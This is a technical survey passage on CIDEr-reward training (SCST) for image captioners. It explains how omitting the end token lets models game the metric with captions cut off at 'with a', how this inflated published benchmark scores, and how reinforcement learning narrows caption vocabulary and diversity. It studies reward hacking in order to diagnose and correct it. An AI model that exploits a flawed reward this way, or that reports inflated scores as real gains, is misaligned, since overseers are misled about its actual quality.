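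The fragment instead ends with "a" followed by the end token. People almost never end a caption that way, so this n-gram has a very high IDF weight and matches nothing. The table below gives it, and the longer n-grams that end with it, a weight of 8, which is the weight of an n-gram that occurs in the references for about 38 of the 113,287 training images. The formula is undefined for an n-gram that no reference contains, but if the code counts it as occurring in one image, it gets the maximum weight, 11.6.

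| Caption | Without the end token | With the end token |
|---|---|---|
| a tall clock tower | 292 | 293 |
| a tall clock tower with a | 330 | 269 |
| a tall clock tower with a flag | 294 | 268 |
| a tall clock tower with a roof | 305 | 287 |

The complete caption's score hardly changes, while the fragment drops from first place to nearly last. The fragment loses the lead because n-grams with unnatural endings have a high weight. If those n-grams had a weight of 4 like the others, it would still lead by 298 to 293.

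Suppose the greedy caption is "a tall clock tower" and the sampled caption adds "with a". Without the end token in the reward, the sample scores 0.38 higher on the training scale, before the further factor of 100. SCST then raises the probability of every choice in the sample, including the choice to stop after "a". With the end token in the reward, the sample scores 0.24 lower, and SCST makes the same choices less probable.

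*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* reports that in the original experiments, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains when the reward left out the end token, despite CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping. Adding the token to the reward solved the problem there, so the fault lies in the reward.

### Scoring against the average reference

With the end token included, "a tall clock tower with a roof" scores 287, six points less than the caption without the roof. The roof is really there, and one of the five writers thought it worth mentioning. To see why leaving it out pays, divide each caption's vector by its length, and write $\mathbf{u}^n(c)$ and $\mathbf{u}^n(s_j)$ for the results. A sum of dot products is the dot product with the sum, so

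$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{u}^n(c)\cdot\mathbf{u}^n(s_j) = \mathbf{u}^n(c)\cdot\bar{\mathbf{u}}^n, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{u}}^n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{u}^n(s_j).$$

For each $n$, CIDEr compares the caption with the average of the reference vectors. If the caption does not repeat n-grams more often than the references do, CIDEr-D does the same with an average that gives more weight to references closer in length to the caption.

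The average vector may not match any caption a person would write. If one writer mentions a roof, another a flag and a third the weather, the average contains a little of each. An n-gram that appears in all five references keeps its full weight in the average, while one that appears in a single reference keeps a fifth. The best-scoring caption is the one whose vector is closest in direction to this average, so the score favours what most writers mentioned, in the words most of them used.

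*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) shows how much adding a true detail can lower a caption's similarity to a reference. The reference is "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field", and an identical caption gets a similarity of 1. Inserting "in red soccer suits" after "people" lowers it to 0.496, nearly as much as leaving out the field, which lowers it to 0.482. Changing "a group of people" to "a couple of boys" and "football" to "soccer" lowers it to 0.261.

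### When a detail is worth mentioning

How many writers must mention a detail before it pays to include it? Take single words only, and suppose that the caption's vector and the references' vectors all have about the same length $N$. Let $S$ be the caption's present similarity to the average reference, $w$ the IDF weight of a new word, and $p$ the share of references that contain it. Adding the word changes the similarity to

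$$\frac{S + p\,(w/N)^2}{\sqrt{1 + (w/N)^2}} \;\approx\; S + \Big(\frac{w}{N}\Big)^2\Big(p - \frac{S}{2}\Big).$$

The numerator grows because the word matches some references, and the denominator grows because the caption's vector gets longer. Under the approximation, which holds when the word is a small part of the caption, adding the word raises the score if the share of references that use it is more than half of the caption's current similarity. The calculation leaves out the length penalty and the longer n-grams that the new word creates.

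A model is often unsure whether the thing is in the picture. If the thing is there with probability $q$, the expected share of references containing the word is $qp$, and the model should include the word only if this share exceeds $S/2$. If the similarity $S$ is 0.3, for example, the threshold is 0.15. The model should then include a word that every writer would use even if it is only 16% sure the thing is there. If one writer in five would use the word, the model should include it only when it is more than 75% sure.

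Chen and colleagues measured how consistently people choose particular words to describe the COCO images. People usually say "elephant" when a photograph contains one, since there is hardly another word for it and the animal is unusual enough to mention. They use adjectives like "bright" much less consistently, and verbs and adjectives generally have lower values of $p$ than nouns such as "elephant" and "tennis". A captioner that maximizes CIDEr should therefore name the main objects even when uncertain, but mention their qualities only when the evidence is strong. Omitting a quality does not lower the score when the references omit it too, and hedging with a phrase like "perhaps a flag" would only add unmatched n-grams.

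None of this requires a model to be inaccurate. A generic caption can be the closest match to what most people would write.

### Expected reward gives no reason for variety

Unlike cross-entropy, expected reward gives a captioner no incentive to keep producing several good captions for the same image. Suppose two captions would score 1.20 and 1.19. A model that produces each half the time has an expected reward of 1.195. Producing only the better one raises this to 1.20, so any use of the second caption slightly lowers the expected reward.

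The expected reward is linear in the captions' probabilities, so giving all the probability to one highest-scoring caption maximizes it. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this for the choice of a single word and uses it to explain why language models' outputs can lose variety under reinforcement learning. The same reasoning applies to whole captions. When two captions tie for the best score, any mixture of them is equally good, so the objective allows variety. But if the model shifts toward one of them by chance, nothing restores the other's probability.

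The training objective favours a single caption for each image under any reward that scores captions one at a time, including one that prefers rich and specific captions. CIDEr influences which caption that is.

Other objectives do preserve variety. One common addition is a KL penalty on drift from the starting model, similar to the one in GRPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimum is then spread out. With a penalty of weight 1, it is

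$$p^*(w) \propto p_0(w)\,e^{r(w)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. If the two captions above were equally probable at the start, they would remain so to within half a percentage point. SCST in its usual form has no such penalty. Wang and Chan got a similar effect by keeping some cross-entropy loss alongside the CIDEr reward, which stopped the distribution from shrinking to a single point. As they increased the weight on CIDEr, more of the captions sampled for an image became identical.

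The argument implies that optimizing CIDEr reduces the variety of captions, but by how much has to be measured. Training stops long before the model reaches the optimum, and when two captions score almost the same, the push toward the higher-scoring one is weak.

### IDF weights and the shrinking vocabulary

Captioners trained on CIDEr also use fewer different words across all images, which the formula alone does not predict. Its IDF weights are meant to favour rare words. In the approximation above, whether adding a word raises or lowers the score depends on how many references contain it, but the size of the change grows with the square of the word's IDF weight. When all five writers say "giraffe", writing "giraffe" raises a model's score much more than a common word could. Vedantam and colleagues found that CIDEr agreed much less well with human judgments without the IDF weights, so the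 preference for informative words has a real effect on the score.

One reply is that rare words tend to fail the test for other reasons. Many are specific verbs and adjectives that only one writer in five would choose. A captioner is also less often confident about them because it has seen few examples of each. When $p$ and $q are both low, the high IDF weight increases the penalty for a mistake, so a common word is the safe choice. This explanation depends on the model as well as the formula, and if it is right, captioners should still use rare words that are easy to recognize and that everyone uses. Wang and Chan also blame the reward, which they say suppresses words that do not help the CIDEr score and encourages common phrases.

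Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, blame the optimizer instead. After cross-entropy training, a captioner already gives most of its probability to words that are frequent in the training captions. Reinforcement learning then samples captions from this model and can reward only the words that appear in the samples. This makes frequent words even more probable and rare words less so. In one of their examples, a captioner gives four different photographs the same caption. It misses details that call for words such as "docked" and "tied", which it never produced during their evaluation.

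Suppose "docked" would be the best word at some point in a caption, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. With one sample per image in each of 20 passes through the data, the chance that the model ever samples the word there is about 2%. Drawing more samples would not remove the disadvantage. The exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to a word's softmax input is the word's probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its average reward exceeds the overall average. If "parked" has a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.05, its gradient is 0.015. Even if the advantage of "docked" were ten times as large, its gradient would be only 0.0005.

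### Evidence from machine translation

Honda and colleagues build on work in machine translation, which uses the same kind of training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues simulated REINFORCE on the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In their translation model, the correct token was outside the top three about half the time.

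Choshen and colleagues also found that REINFORCE concentrates probability on the most likely tokens when every token earns the same reward. The model samples these tokens most often, and each time it does, the update makes them more likely. This result does not directly apply to SCST, where a constant reward would always equal the baseline and leave the model unchanged. The slow learning of improbable tokens is more relevant, because subtracting a baseline does not make the model sample them more often.

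Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, took a more favourable view of reinforcement learning. In their experiments, a constant reward brought almost no improvement, while an informative one improved translations of an unfamiliar kind of text by up to 4.5 BLEU points. Training could also raise the rank of improbable words. Sampling such words more often moved more of the correct ones out of the lowest ranks. Subtracting a baseline from the reward also helped, because the model could then lower the probability of bad samples.

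Their results are still compatible with the explanation that Honda and colleagues propose. On familiar text, subtracting the average reward as a baseline did not reduce the concentration of probability. The average probability of the top token rose by 27.8%, against 24.8% without a baseline. So the reward does guide what the model learns, but training can also concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely.

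*Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) tested several ways of choosing words, including raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the word probabilities without changing their order. Higher temperatures made a CIDEr-trained model's captions more diverse, but at every setting the model offered a worse combination of diversity and accuracy than a cross-entropy model. If SCST had only sharpened the captioner's distribution, a higher temperature could easily have undone it, so training must have changed which captions the model prefers. CIDEr might have made unusual captions less likely, or the optimizer might have neglected them. Either explanation could account for the result.

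The two explanations predict different results if only the reward changes. If the formula is mainly responsible, the same optimizer with a reward for distinctive captions should bring back many of the missing words. If the optimizer is mainly responsible, a new reward should help much less because the model would still rarely sample those words, and it would need to be shown human captions that contain them. Both causes could contribute, with CIDEr discouraging rare details and the optimizer making them hard to rediscover.

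## Experiments on captions that end in mid-phrase

If the arithmetic is right, a captioner should learn to end captions in mid-phrase when the reward ignores the end token, and should stop doing so when the reward counts it. The inventors of SCST saw both effects in their experiments but gave no figures. Later groups counted these incomplete endings, measured how much they added to CIDEr, and looked for the cause in other researchers' code.

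### First reports

Rennie and colleagues report in the supplement to *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* that sentence fragments dominated the gains in CIDEr until they included the end token when computing the score, which "completely resolved this issue". They do not report what share of captions had ended badly or how many points the score fell after the change. Researchers who read only the main paper would have had little reason to think the end token mattered.

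*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same problem in video captions, such as "a girl is applying makeup to her" and "a woman is talking about a". It suggests that the captioner had trouble predicting the end token, while word pairs such as "to her" and "about a" were common enough in human captions to earn some reward. It says that adding the end token to the references when computing the reward "substantially prevents" such captions, but does not claim to eliminate them. It gives no counts either. Since both the problem and the remedy also appeared with another kind of data, they were probably not quirks of one group's program.

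### How much of the gain came from the endings

In 2018, Guo and colleagues trained two captioners on COCO with SCST, a plain one that compresses the photograph into a single vector and one with attention. The plain model ended 46.4% of its captions with phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a", and the attention model did so in 43.7%. One caption, "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", scored 146.5.

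They then cut the dangling endings off and scored what remained.

| Metric | Plain: cross-entropy | Plain: SCST | Plain: SCST, endings cut | Attention: cross-entropy | Attention: SCST | Attention: SCST, endings cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 51.7 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
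| METEOR | 24.2 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

SCST had raised CIDEr by 12.0 points for the plain captioner and 10.6 for the one with attention. Removing the incomplete endings lowered the scores by 5.7 and 4.9 points, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from words that add no information. METEOR had risen slightly under SCST, but without the endings it fell below its level before reinforcement learning.

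Because the rest of each caption stays the same, this comparison isolates what the fragments contributed to the score. It cannot show what the same captioners would have scored if trained on a reward that did not encourage fragments, since a captioner that stops at "with a" is not trained to choose a good next word. FC-2K, the simplest captioner of Rennie and colleagues, gained 15.4 CIDEr points from a similar starting score, and its METEOR score also rose. Rennie and colleagues had presumably included the end token in the reward by then. The comparison with FC-2K is loose, because Guo and colleagues used only 82,783 training images, fewer than in the usual Karpathy split. Still, it suggests that SCST can produce a large gain without fragments, and that "nearly half" applies to these two runs and not to the method in general.

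### Restricting what the captioner can sample

To prevent these endings, Guo and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and limit the words that the captioner may try during training. They list every four-word sequence that occurs at least five times in the COCO training captions. At each step, the captioner may pick a word only if that word and the three before it form a sequence on the list. After "tower with a", it could pick a word such as "large", but it could not stop, because people hardly ever end a caption there. For this to work, the list has to treat the end token as a word, since "tower with a" is itself an ordinary sequence. The captioner is never rewarded for ending in mid-phrase because it never samples such a caption. The restriction leaves an average of 56 choices per step out of more than 9,000.

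Their method also samples ten captions per image and updates the network only on the best of them, so comparing it with ordinary SCST tests both changes together.

Reviewers prompted them to try a more flexible filter as well. A small language model, trained on COCO captions without the images, estimates how probable each next word is, and the captioner may use only words above a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.00005 and doubles with every word. By the twelfth word it is just over 0.1, so the filter is strictest near the end of a long caption, where the fragments occur.

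The results for the captioner with attention were as follows.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Dangling endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 105.7 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| SCST, endings cut | 100.8 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Three-word runs | 100.4 | 28.7 | 51.8 | 25.0 | 0% |
| Four-word runs | 102.0 | 30.2 | 53.6 | 25.6 | 0% |
| Language model | 105.9 | 32.8 | 54.1 | 25.4 | 0% |

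The filter based on four-word runs did slightly better than trimmed SCST on CIDEr and slightly worse on BLEU-4, so on these scores it is hardly better than deleting the endings afterwards. The language-model filter did much better and matched the score of the fragment-writing captioner without producing any fragments. The plain captioner fell slightly short of such a match, scoring 99.4 with the language-model filter and 101.8 with ordinary SCST. Guo and colleagues also report that, with filtering, their method learned almost twice as fast as SCST, measured by CIDEr after trimming.

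On the COCO server, which scores captions untrimmed, ordinary SCST had the highest CIDEr score at 109.3, against 104.7 for four-word runs and 104.3 for the language model. Yet 72.7% of its captions had dangling endings. Guo and colleagues do not explain why this rate was so much higher than the 43.7% on their own test images.

Ten volunteers then compared captions from ordinary SCST with captions from the four-word filter on 200 test images. They saw each image with the two captions in random order and could prefer either or call them almost the same. At least five people judged each image. They preferred the filtered caption in 400 comparisons and the ordinary one in 251, and called the captions almost the same in 349. The filtered caption was therefore chosen in 61% of the comparisons where the volunteer had a preference.

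That margin is modest if more than four in ten of the SCST captions broke off in mid-phrase. The volunteers could also choose "almost the same" when both captions were bad, and a stray "with a" at the end may have mattered less to them than a wrongly named object. Guo and colleagues do not separate comparisons with incomplete SCST captions from those with complete ones, so their test supports the filtered captioner as a whole but does not measure how much readers minded the endings.

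They also counted how many captions were new, meaning absent from the training set, and found 77.8% with the filter and 59.3% without it. People almost never end a caption with "with a", so nearly any caption with such a fragment would count as new. If the SCST captions were counted untrimmed, their fragments could account for most of the 59.3%, which would mean that SCST was repeating complete human captions much more often than the figure suggests.

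### The same captioner with and without the token

The cleanest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who changed only the treatment of the end token. They trained four three-layer Transformer captioners with cross-entropy, each from a different random seed. They then ran SCST twice from each model's weights, once with the token and once without it. They also trimmed the dangling endings from the captions of the models trained without the token and rescored those captions.

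| CIDEr-D | Token included | Token omitted | Token omitted, endings cut | Dangling endings when omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, average of four | 128.9 | 130.9 | 127.3 | 49.6% |
| Validation images, average of four | 126.9 | 129.8 | 126.0 | 48.6% |
| Test images, ensemble of the four | 133.0 | 134.9 | 131.2 | 50.2% |

Omitting the token raised the score for all four seeds, by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the test images and 2.0 to 4.3 on the validation images. The maximum gain of 4.1 in the paper's abstract comes from a different captioner. Four seeds are enough to show that omitting the token raises the score, but too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

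On the test images, trimming the fragments lowered the score by 3.6 points, from 130.9 to 127.3. The trimmed captions scored 1.6 points lower than those of the model trained with the token. Omitting the token therefore appears to do some damage beyond the last few words, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it interferes with meaningful content. Part of the 1.6 points may reflect the length penalty, since trimming shortens the captions.

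If trimmed captions generally score about 1.6 points below what a properly trained captioner would reach, then about a third of the gain in the earlier result from Guo and colleagues' captioners came from the faulty reward, rather than almost half. This is a rough guess because their captioners were much weaker than this one.

Of the captions that ended in mid-phrase, 89.8% ended in "a". The others ended in words such as "in", "of", "the" and "with". Hu and colleagues also counted captions ending in "on". A caption can legitimately end in "on", but here the word mostly appeared in odd phrases such as "a street with a bus on". These captions were only a small fraction of the total.

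The share of captions that ended in mid-phrase rose during training and levelled off at about half. This plateau fits the CIDEr formula, since adding a fragment does not raise every caption's score. Hu and colleagues found no simple rule for which captions ended in a fragment.

The scores in the table exclude the end token, as the benchmark's do. A captioner trained with the token in its reward is optimizing a slightly different measure from the one used to rank it, so it scores about two points lower. Adding the token to the training reward stops captions from ending in mid-phrase, but the benchmark remains as easy to exploit as before.

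### Two places to lose a token

An SCST program can include or omit the end token when it counts n-grams for the IDF weights before training, and separately when it scores sampled captions against their references during training. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations.

| | IDF counts include the token | IDF counts omit the token |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored captions include the token** | Baseline score, no dangling endings | Lower score, dangling endings |
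| **Scored captions omit the token** | Lower score, dangling endings | Higher score, dangling endings |

Only consistent inclusion prevents the problem, but consistent omission is the version that raises the benchmark score. Most popular programs were consistent one way or the other. Hu and colleagues give no figures for the mixed versions and report only whether the score was higher or lower.

When the captions include the end token but the IDF counts do not, the weights are probably the cause. Every n-gram containing the token is then missing from the counts, and many programs give missing n-grams the maximum weight, whether the ending is natural or not. If no reference for an image ends in "tower", a caption that stops there loses as much score as one that stops at "a", so the fragment gets no extra penalty.

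The lower score of the opposite mixture is harder to explain. Appending a token to the references does not change how many images have "tower with a" in their references, so the IDF weights of ordinary n-grams stay the same. If the scored captions and references have no end token, the reward should be the same as when the token is omitted everywhere. The lower score must then come from another detail of the program or from chance.

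A mismatch may help reconcile the early results. Rennie and colleagues had already published the remedy when Guo and colleagues found dangling endings in almost half of their captions. Guo and colleagues do not mention whether their reward counted the end token. They attribute the problem to the reward function in general and compare it to one in text summarization, where a system trained only on ROUGE had scored well but written text that was hard to read.

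Guo and colleagues built their captioners on *self-critical.pytorch*, a public implementation of SCST by Ruotian Luo. In *Medical Image Caption*, an early copy of that code adapted for X-ray images, the reward function keeps the end token when it converts a caption for scoring, and the counting script appends the token to every reference. The program drops the token when it evaluates finished captions, as the benchmark requires. Hu and colleagues later inspected a newer version of Luo's code and found that it also included the token.

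So the original code was probably sound, yet the captions of Guo and colleagues closely resemble those of a captioner trained without the token, both in how often they end in mid-phrase and in the endings themselves. The most likely explanation is that they lost the token while modifying the code. They could also have used IDF counts that lacked it, since in Luo's code the user produces those counts with a separate script before training. Neither possibility is confirmed, and the remedy itself could conceivably have failed.

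A later release of *self-critical.pytorch* added a function for removing bad endings, credited to the paper by Guo and colleagues. The addition may mean that some users still ran into such endings, but the release note includes no reason for it, and the library also supports rewards other than CIDEr, such as BLEU.

### Published systems that omit the token

Readers can rarely tell from a paper's example captions whether the end-of-sequence token was counted, because about half of the captions look normal even when it was not. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for the code of 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022. They classed 12 as including the token and 8 as omitting it in both places, and could find no code for the other 5.

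None of the four systems from 2018 and 2019 with available code omitted the token. One of four did in 2020, all three in 2021, and four of nine in 2022. Hu and colleagues attribute this to competition. A researcher who knows about the token has to choose between lower scores and worse sentences, while a newcomer looking for a strong program to build on will tend to find one that omits it. Choosing programs by their CIDEr scores is enough to spread broken captions, even if no one prefers them.

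Copying is another part of the explanation. The code links for two of the 2021 systems, GET and DLCT, lead to the same repository, and M² (2020) and CaMEL (2022) come from the same laboratory. The eight omissions are therefore not all independent, and a single oversight may have passed from one project to the next.

To see how much the choice matters for other captioners, Hu and colleagues retrained three systems that include the token, this time without it: AoANet (2019), X-Transformer (2020) and an ensemble of their own ExpansionNet (2022).

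| System | Test: included | Test: omitted | Gain | Validation: included | Validation: omitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet | 127.6 | 131.0 | 3.4 | 126.2 | 130.3 | 4.1 |
| X-Transformer | 131.8 | 133.5 | 1.7 | 130.1 | 132.3 | 2.2 |
| ExpansionNet | 143.7 | 145.3 | 1.6 | 143.0 | 145.7 | 2.7 |

All three systems gained, so the effect does not depend on one architecture. But each system had only one run of each kind, and the number of reinforcement learning passes ranged from 12 to 25, so the differences between the gains may not mean much.

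Gains of this size can change rankings. M², which omits the token, has a published score of 131.2, 1.4 points above AoANet, which includes it and has 129.8. That lead is smaller than any of the three gains on the test images. CaMEL scores 138.9 without the token, 0.7 points above PureT, which scores 138.2 with it. In both cases the order could easily reverse if the two systems treated the token the same way.

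Larger differences in score are less likely to come from omitting the end-of-sequence token. GRIT omits it and scored 144.2, which is 3.8 points above ExpansionNet's single-model score. That difference is larger than any gain measured on the test images from the omission. OFA includes the token and had the highest score of all 25 systems, 154.9. The omission therefore makes close scores hard to compare but explains little of the field's progress from about 120 to 155.

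### A signature for reporting

Hu and colleagues proposed that researchers state in every paper which version they used, but did not ask them to withdraw results or settle on one version. They wrote a Python library, *SacreEOS*, that produces a one-line signature recording whether training counted the end token, which metric served as the reward and with what settings, and how the program computed the baseline. They modeled it on SacreBLEU, a tool from machine translation, where differences in how programs split text into words had made BLEU scores hard to compare.

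Researchers with an existing system can get a signature by answering a few questions at the command line. New projects can use the library to compute the SCST loss. The library then writes the signature automatically and checks that the captions and references are consistent with the chosen version. It offers both versions and has no default because many established systems already use each one.

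The library comes with a small demonstration that trains a captioner with and without the token. In the sample output, the captioner produces 531 dangling endings without the token and none with it. According to a note, the version with the token may also produce a few, because the demonstration uses so little training data. Including the token means that dangling endings reduce the reward on average, but a poorly trained captioner can still write one.

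Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature entered by hand is only as reliable as the person entering it. The idea does not seem to have caught on, and later papers can still leave unclear which version they used. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, for example, defines the reward in SCST simply as the CIDEr score, which fits either version.

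## Counts of vocabulary, diversity and distinctiveness

A reader can spot a caption that breaks off at "with a" without seeing any others. The caption "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" is fine by itself, but it becomes a fault when a captioner produces it for every surfing photograph, or repeats it each time someone asks for another description of the same photograph. Researchers must compare thousands of captions to detect this repetition.

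Luo (2021), in *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images*, distinguishes variety across a whole test set, such as the number of different words a captioner uses, from variety among several captions sampled for one image. "Diversity" here means the second kind. Distinctiveness differs from both, since a captioner could always give an image the same caption and that caption could still fit no other image.

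### Vocabulary

Wang and Chan collected ten captions per image from each of several captioners on the 5,000 Karpathy test images. The captioners included two versions of Att2in, an attention-based model by Rennie and colleagues, one trained with cross-entropy alone and the other trained on CIDEr. CIDEr training drastically reduced the number of different words used. Most captioners relied on about 2,000 common words. The 25,000 captions written by people contained more different words than the 50,000 from any captioner.

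Honda and colleagues counted the different words in captions generated with beam search, one per test image. After CIDEr training, Att2in used 445 of the 9,487 words in its vocabulary across 5,000 captions. A version with further cross-entropy training instead of CIDEr training used 689. Most of the vocabulary therefore went unused even without reinforcement learning, and CIDEr training reduced the number of words used by about a third.

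Such counts depend heavily on how words are selected from the captioner's predictions. Luo and Shakhnarovich sampled five captions per image from a cross-entropy captioner without attention, at different temperatures. A temperature below 1 favours the most probable words more strongly. The METEOR and SPICE scores in this table are for the most probable of the five captions.

| Temperature | Distinct words | Captions absent from the training set | METEOR | SPICE |
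|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1,219 | 58.3% | 26.6 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,683 | 75.6% | 26.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 3,206 | 94.4% | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 4,875 | 98.7% | 21.4 | 14.4 |

The same network used four times as many words at a temperature of 1 as at 0.33, but its captions agreed much less with the references, and many of the extra words were probably mistakes. A larger vocabulary is therefore not necessarily better, and a fair comparison requires both captioners to choose words in the same way. In Wang and Chan's study, a more advanced cross-entropy captioner sampled fewer different words than an older one. They suggest that captioners built for accuracy learn to prefer common words, but the older captioner may also have sampled more wrong words.

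### Self-CIDEr

Researchers had often measured diversity with mBLEU, the average BLEU score of each caption in a set against all the others. A high mBLEU means little diversity. Wang and Chan objected that mBLEU pools the n-grams of the other captions and so loses the differences between individual ones. In their example, the set "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing" gets the same mBLEU as three copies of "zebras grazing".

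Their alternative, Self-CIDEr, compares every pair. For $m$ captions of one image, it fills an $m \times m$ table $K$ with the CIDEr similarity of each caption to each other one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_m$ of that table. Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent pattern of wording in the set. The score is

$$\text{Self-CIDEr} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

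If all the captions are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. If no two captions share an n-gram, the eigenvalues are all equal, the fraction is $1/m$ and the score is 1.

The captions "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field" and the same sentence without the field have a similarity of 0.482. The eigenvalues of their similarity matrix are 1.482 and 0.518, with square roots 1.217 and 0.720. The larger root's share of the total is 0.628, so the score is $-\log_2 0.628$, or 0.67. If nine of ten captions are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and eight zeros, the largest root's share is 3/4, and the score is 0.12.

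Wang and Chan compared Self-CIDEr with people's judgments on 100 images. For each image, three workers read nine sets of captions, one written by humans and eight by captioning models, and rated the diversity of each set from 0 to 1. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.616 with Self-CIDEr and 0.585 with a version of mBLEU. Self-CIDEr thus matches perceived diversity reasonably well, but only slightly better than the measure it was meant to replace.

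Self-CIDEr also does not measure accuracy, so it needs to be reported with a score that does. Luo points out that random sentences would score well. In Wang and Chan's ranking, two cross-entropy captioners that sampled freely scored higher than the human captions, although their captions were often wrong or clumsy.

### Ten samples, nearly one caption

Wang and Chan found that the captions Att2in sampled for an image were nearly always completely different from one another after cross-entropy training, but "almost always the same" after CIDEr training.

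Shi, Li and Wang (2021), in *Partial Off-policy Learning*, evaluated five captioners trained by reinforcement learning, including Att2in, Up-Down and AoANet. The captioners' Self-CIDEr scores ranged from 0.115 to 0.174, while the human captions scored 0.888. Between 11.5% and 17.8% of the captions in a sampled set were distinct, which is fewer than two different captions if there are ten per image, the number Wang and Chan used. For one photograph, the CIDEr-trained captioner produced "A train is sitting on the tracks" five times out of five. The human captions mention the train's many colours, its boxcars and the forest beside the track.

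Set size cannot account for a gap this wide. The human sets have only five captions each, and Self-CIDEr can change with set size, but Wang and Chan tried sets of two, five, eight and ten captions and found little effect on captioners whose samples were nearly all alike or nearly all different.

Someone who sees only one caption per image won't notice this repetition, but it matters when software offers a choice of descriptions, as a presentation program might, or when a second model picks the best of several candidates. Sampling more captions from a CIDEr-trained captioner gives the second model few distinct candidates to choose from. The repetition also leaves SCST with little training signal, because a sample identical to the greedy caption produces no update.

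### Recovering diversity by mixing losses or changing the temperature

Wang and Chan combined cross-entropy with the CIDEr reward, trying weights on the reward from 0 to 20. Higher weights made the sampled captions more accurate but less diverse. They considered a weight of 5 a good balance, fairly close to human captions on both measures. They call balancing cross-entropy and the CIDEr reward the most effective way to bridge the gap between cross-entropy and CIDEr training.

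Luo and Shakhnarovich found that changing the sampling temperature has the same effect without retraining. A cross-entropy captioner sampled at a temperature of 0.5 had an average CIDEr of 94.1 and a Self-CIDEr of 0.717. It also scored higher than the mixed captioners on AllSPICE, a measure they introduced to capture both accuracy and diversity. AllSPICE merges the objects, attributes and relations from all the sampled captions into one graph and compares it with the graph of the references. Repeating a caption doesn't change the score, while adding a correct new detail raises it and adding a wrong one lowers it.

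Raising the temperature of a CIDEr-trained captioner does not close the gap with one trained on cross-entropy. Luo and Shakhnarovich got the same result with beam search, with a variant that makes the candidates differ, and on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset. They guess this is because CIDEr training makes a few words dominate and leaves the probabilities of the rest noisy.

Raising the sampling temperature can make bad words much more likely. Suppose a captioner gives one good word a probability of 0.95 and divides the other 0.05 equally among 50 bad words. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability by its square root and rescales. The good word's share falls to 38%, and the bad words' combined share rises from 5% to 62%. Consistent with this, sampling only from the few most probable words, which excludes the improbable ones, worked best for the CIDEr-trained captioner, though it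 still did not match the one trained with cross-entropy.

### Distinctiveness and the output layer

To measure distinctiveness, Honda and colleagues gave each caption to a separately trained retrieval model, which ranked all 5,000 test images by how well they matched it. Recall at 1 (R@1) is the share of captions for which the model ranked the correct image first. Random guessing would succeed for one caption in 5,000.

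In the researchers' example, a Transformer trained on CIDEr gave four photographs the same caption. They attribute this to a limited vocabulary, since SCST reinforces words that are already common. To check, they sorted the vocabulary by frequency into 200 groups of about 47 words and sampled five captions for every training image. The CIDEr-trained captioner used words from the most common groups far more often than people or a cross-entropy captioner did. Att2in and Up-Down showed the same pattern.

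If captions lack distinctiveness because the model uses too few words, restoring the missing words should help. Honda and colleagues froze all of the CIDEr-trained network except its output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, and retrained that layer with cross-entropy for one pass through the human captions. For the Transformer, this took about seven minutes, compared with 81 hours for the reinforcement learning. "Cross-entropy only" in the table is their baseline without reinforcement learning.

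| Captioner and training | Distinct words | Distinct captions | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in, CIDEr | 445 | 2,524 | 117.4 | 16.3 |
| Att2in, output layer retrained | 880 | 3,156 | 115.4 | 20.1 |
| Att2in, cross-entropy only | 689 | 2,845 | 110.7 | 19.0 |
| Up-Down, CIDEr | 577 | 3,103 | 122.7 | 21.1 |
| Up-Down, output layer retrained | 1,190 | 3,788 | 115.9 | 25.0 |
| Up-Down, cross-entropy only | 878 | 3,126 | 109.2 | 21.8 |
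| Transformer, CIDEr | 753 | 3,433 | 127.7 | 26.6 |
| Transformer, output layer retrained | 1,458 | 3,959 | 118.7 | 30.6 |
| Transformer, cross-entropy only | 935 | 3,599 | 112.2 | 26.5 |

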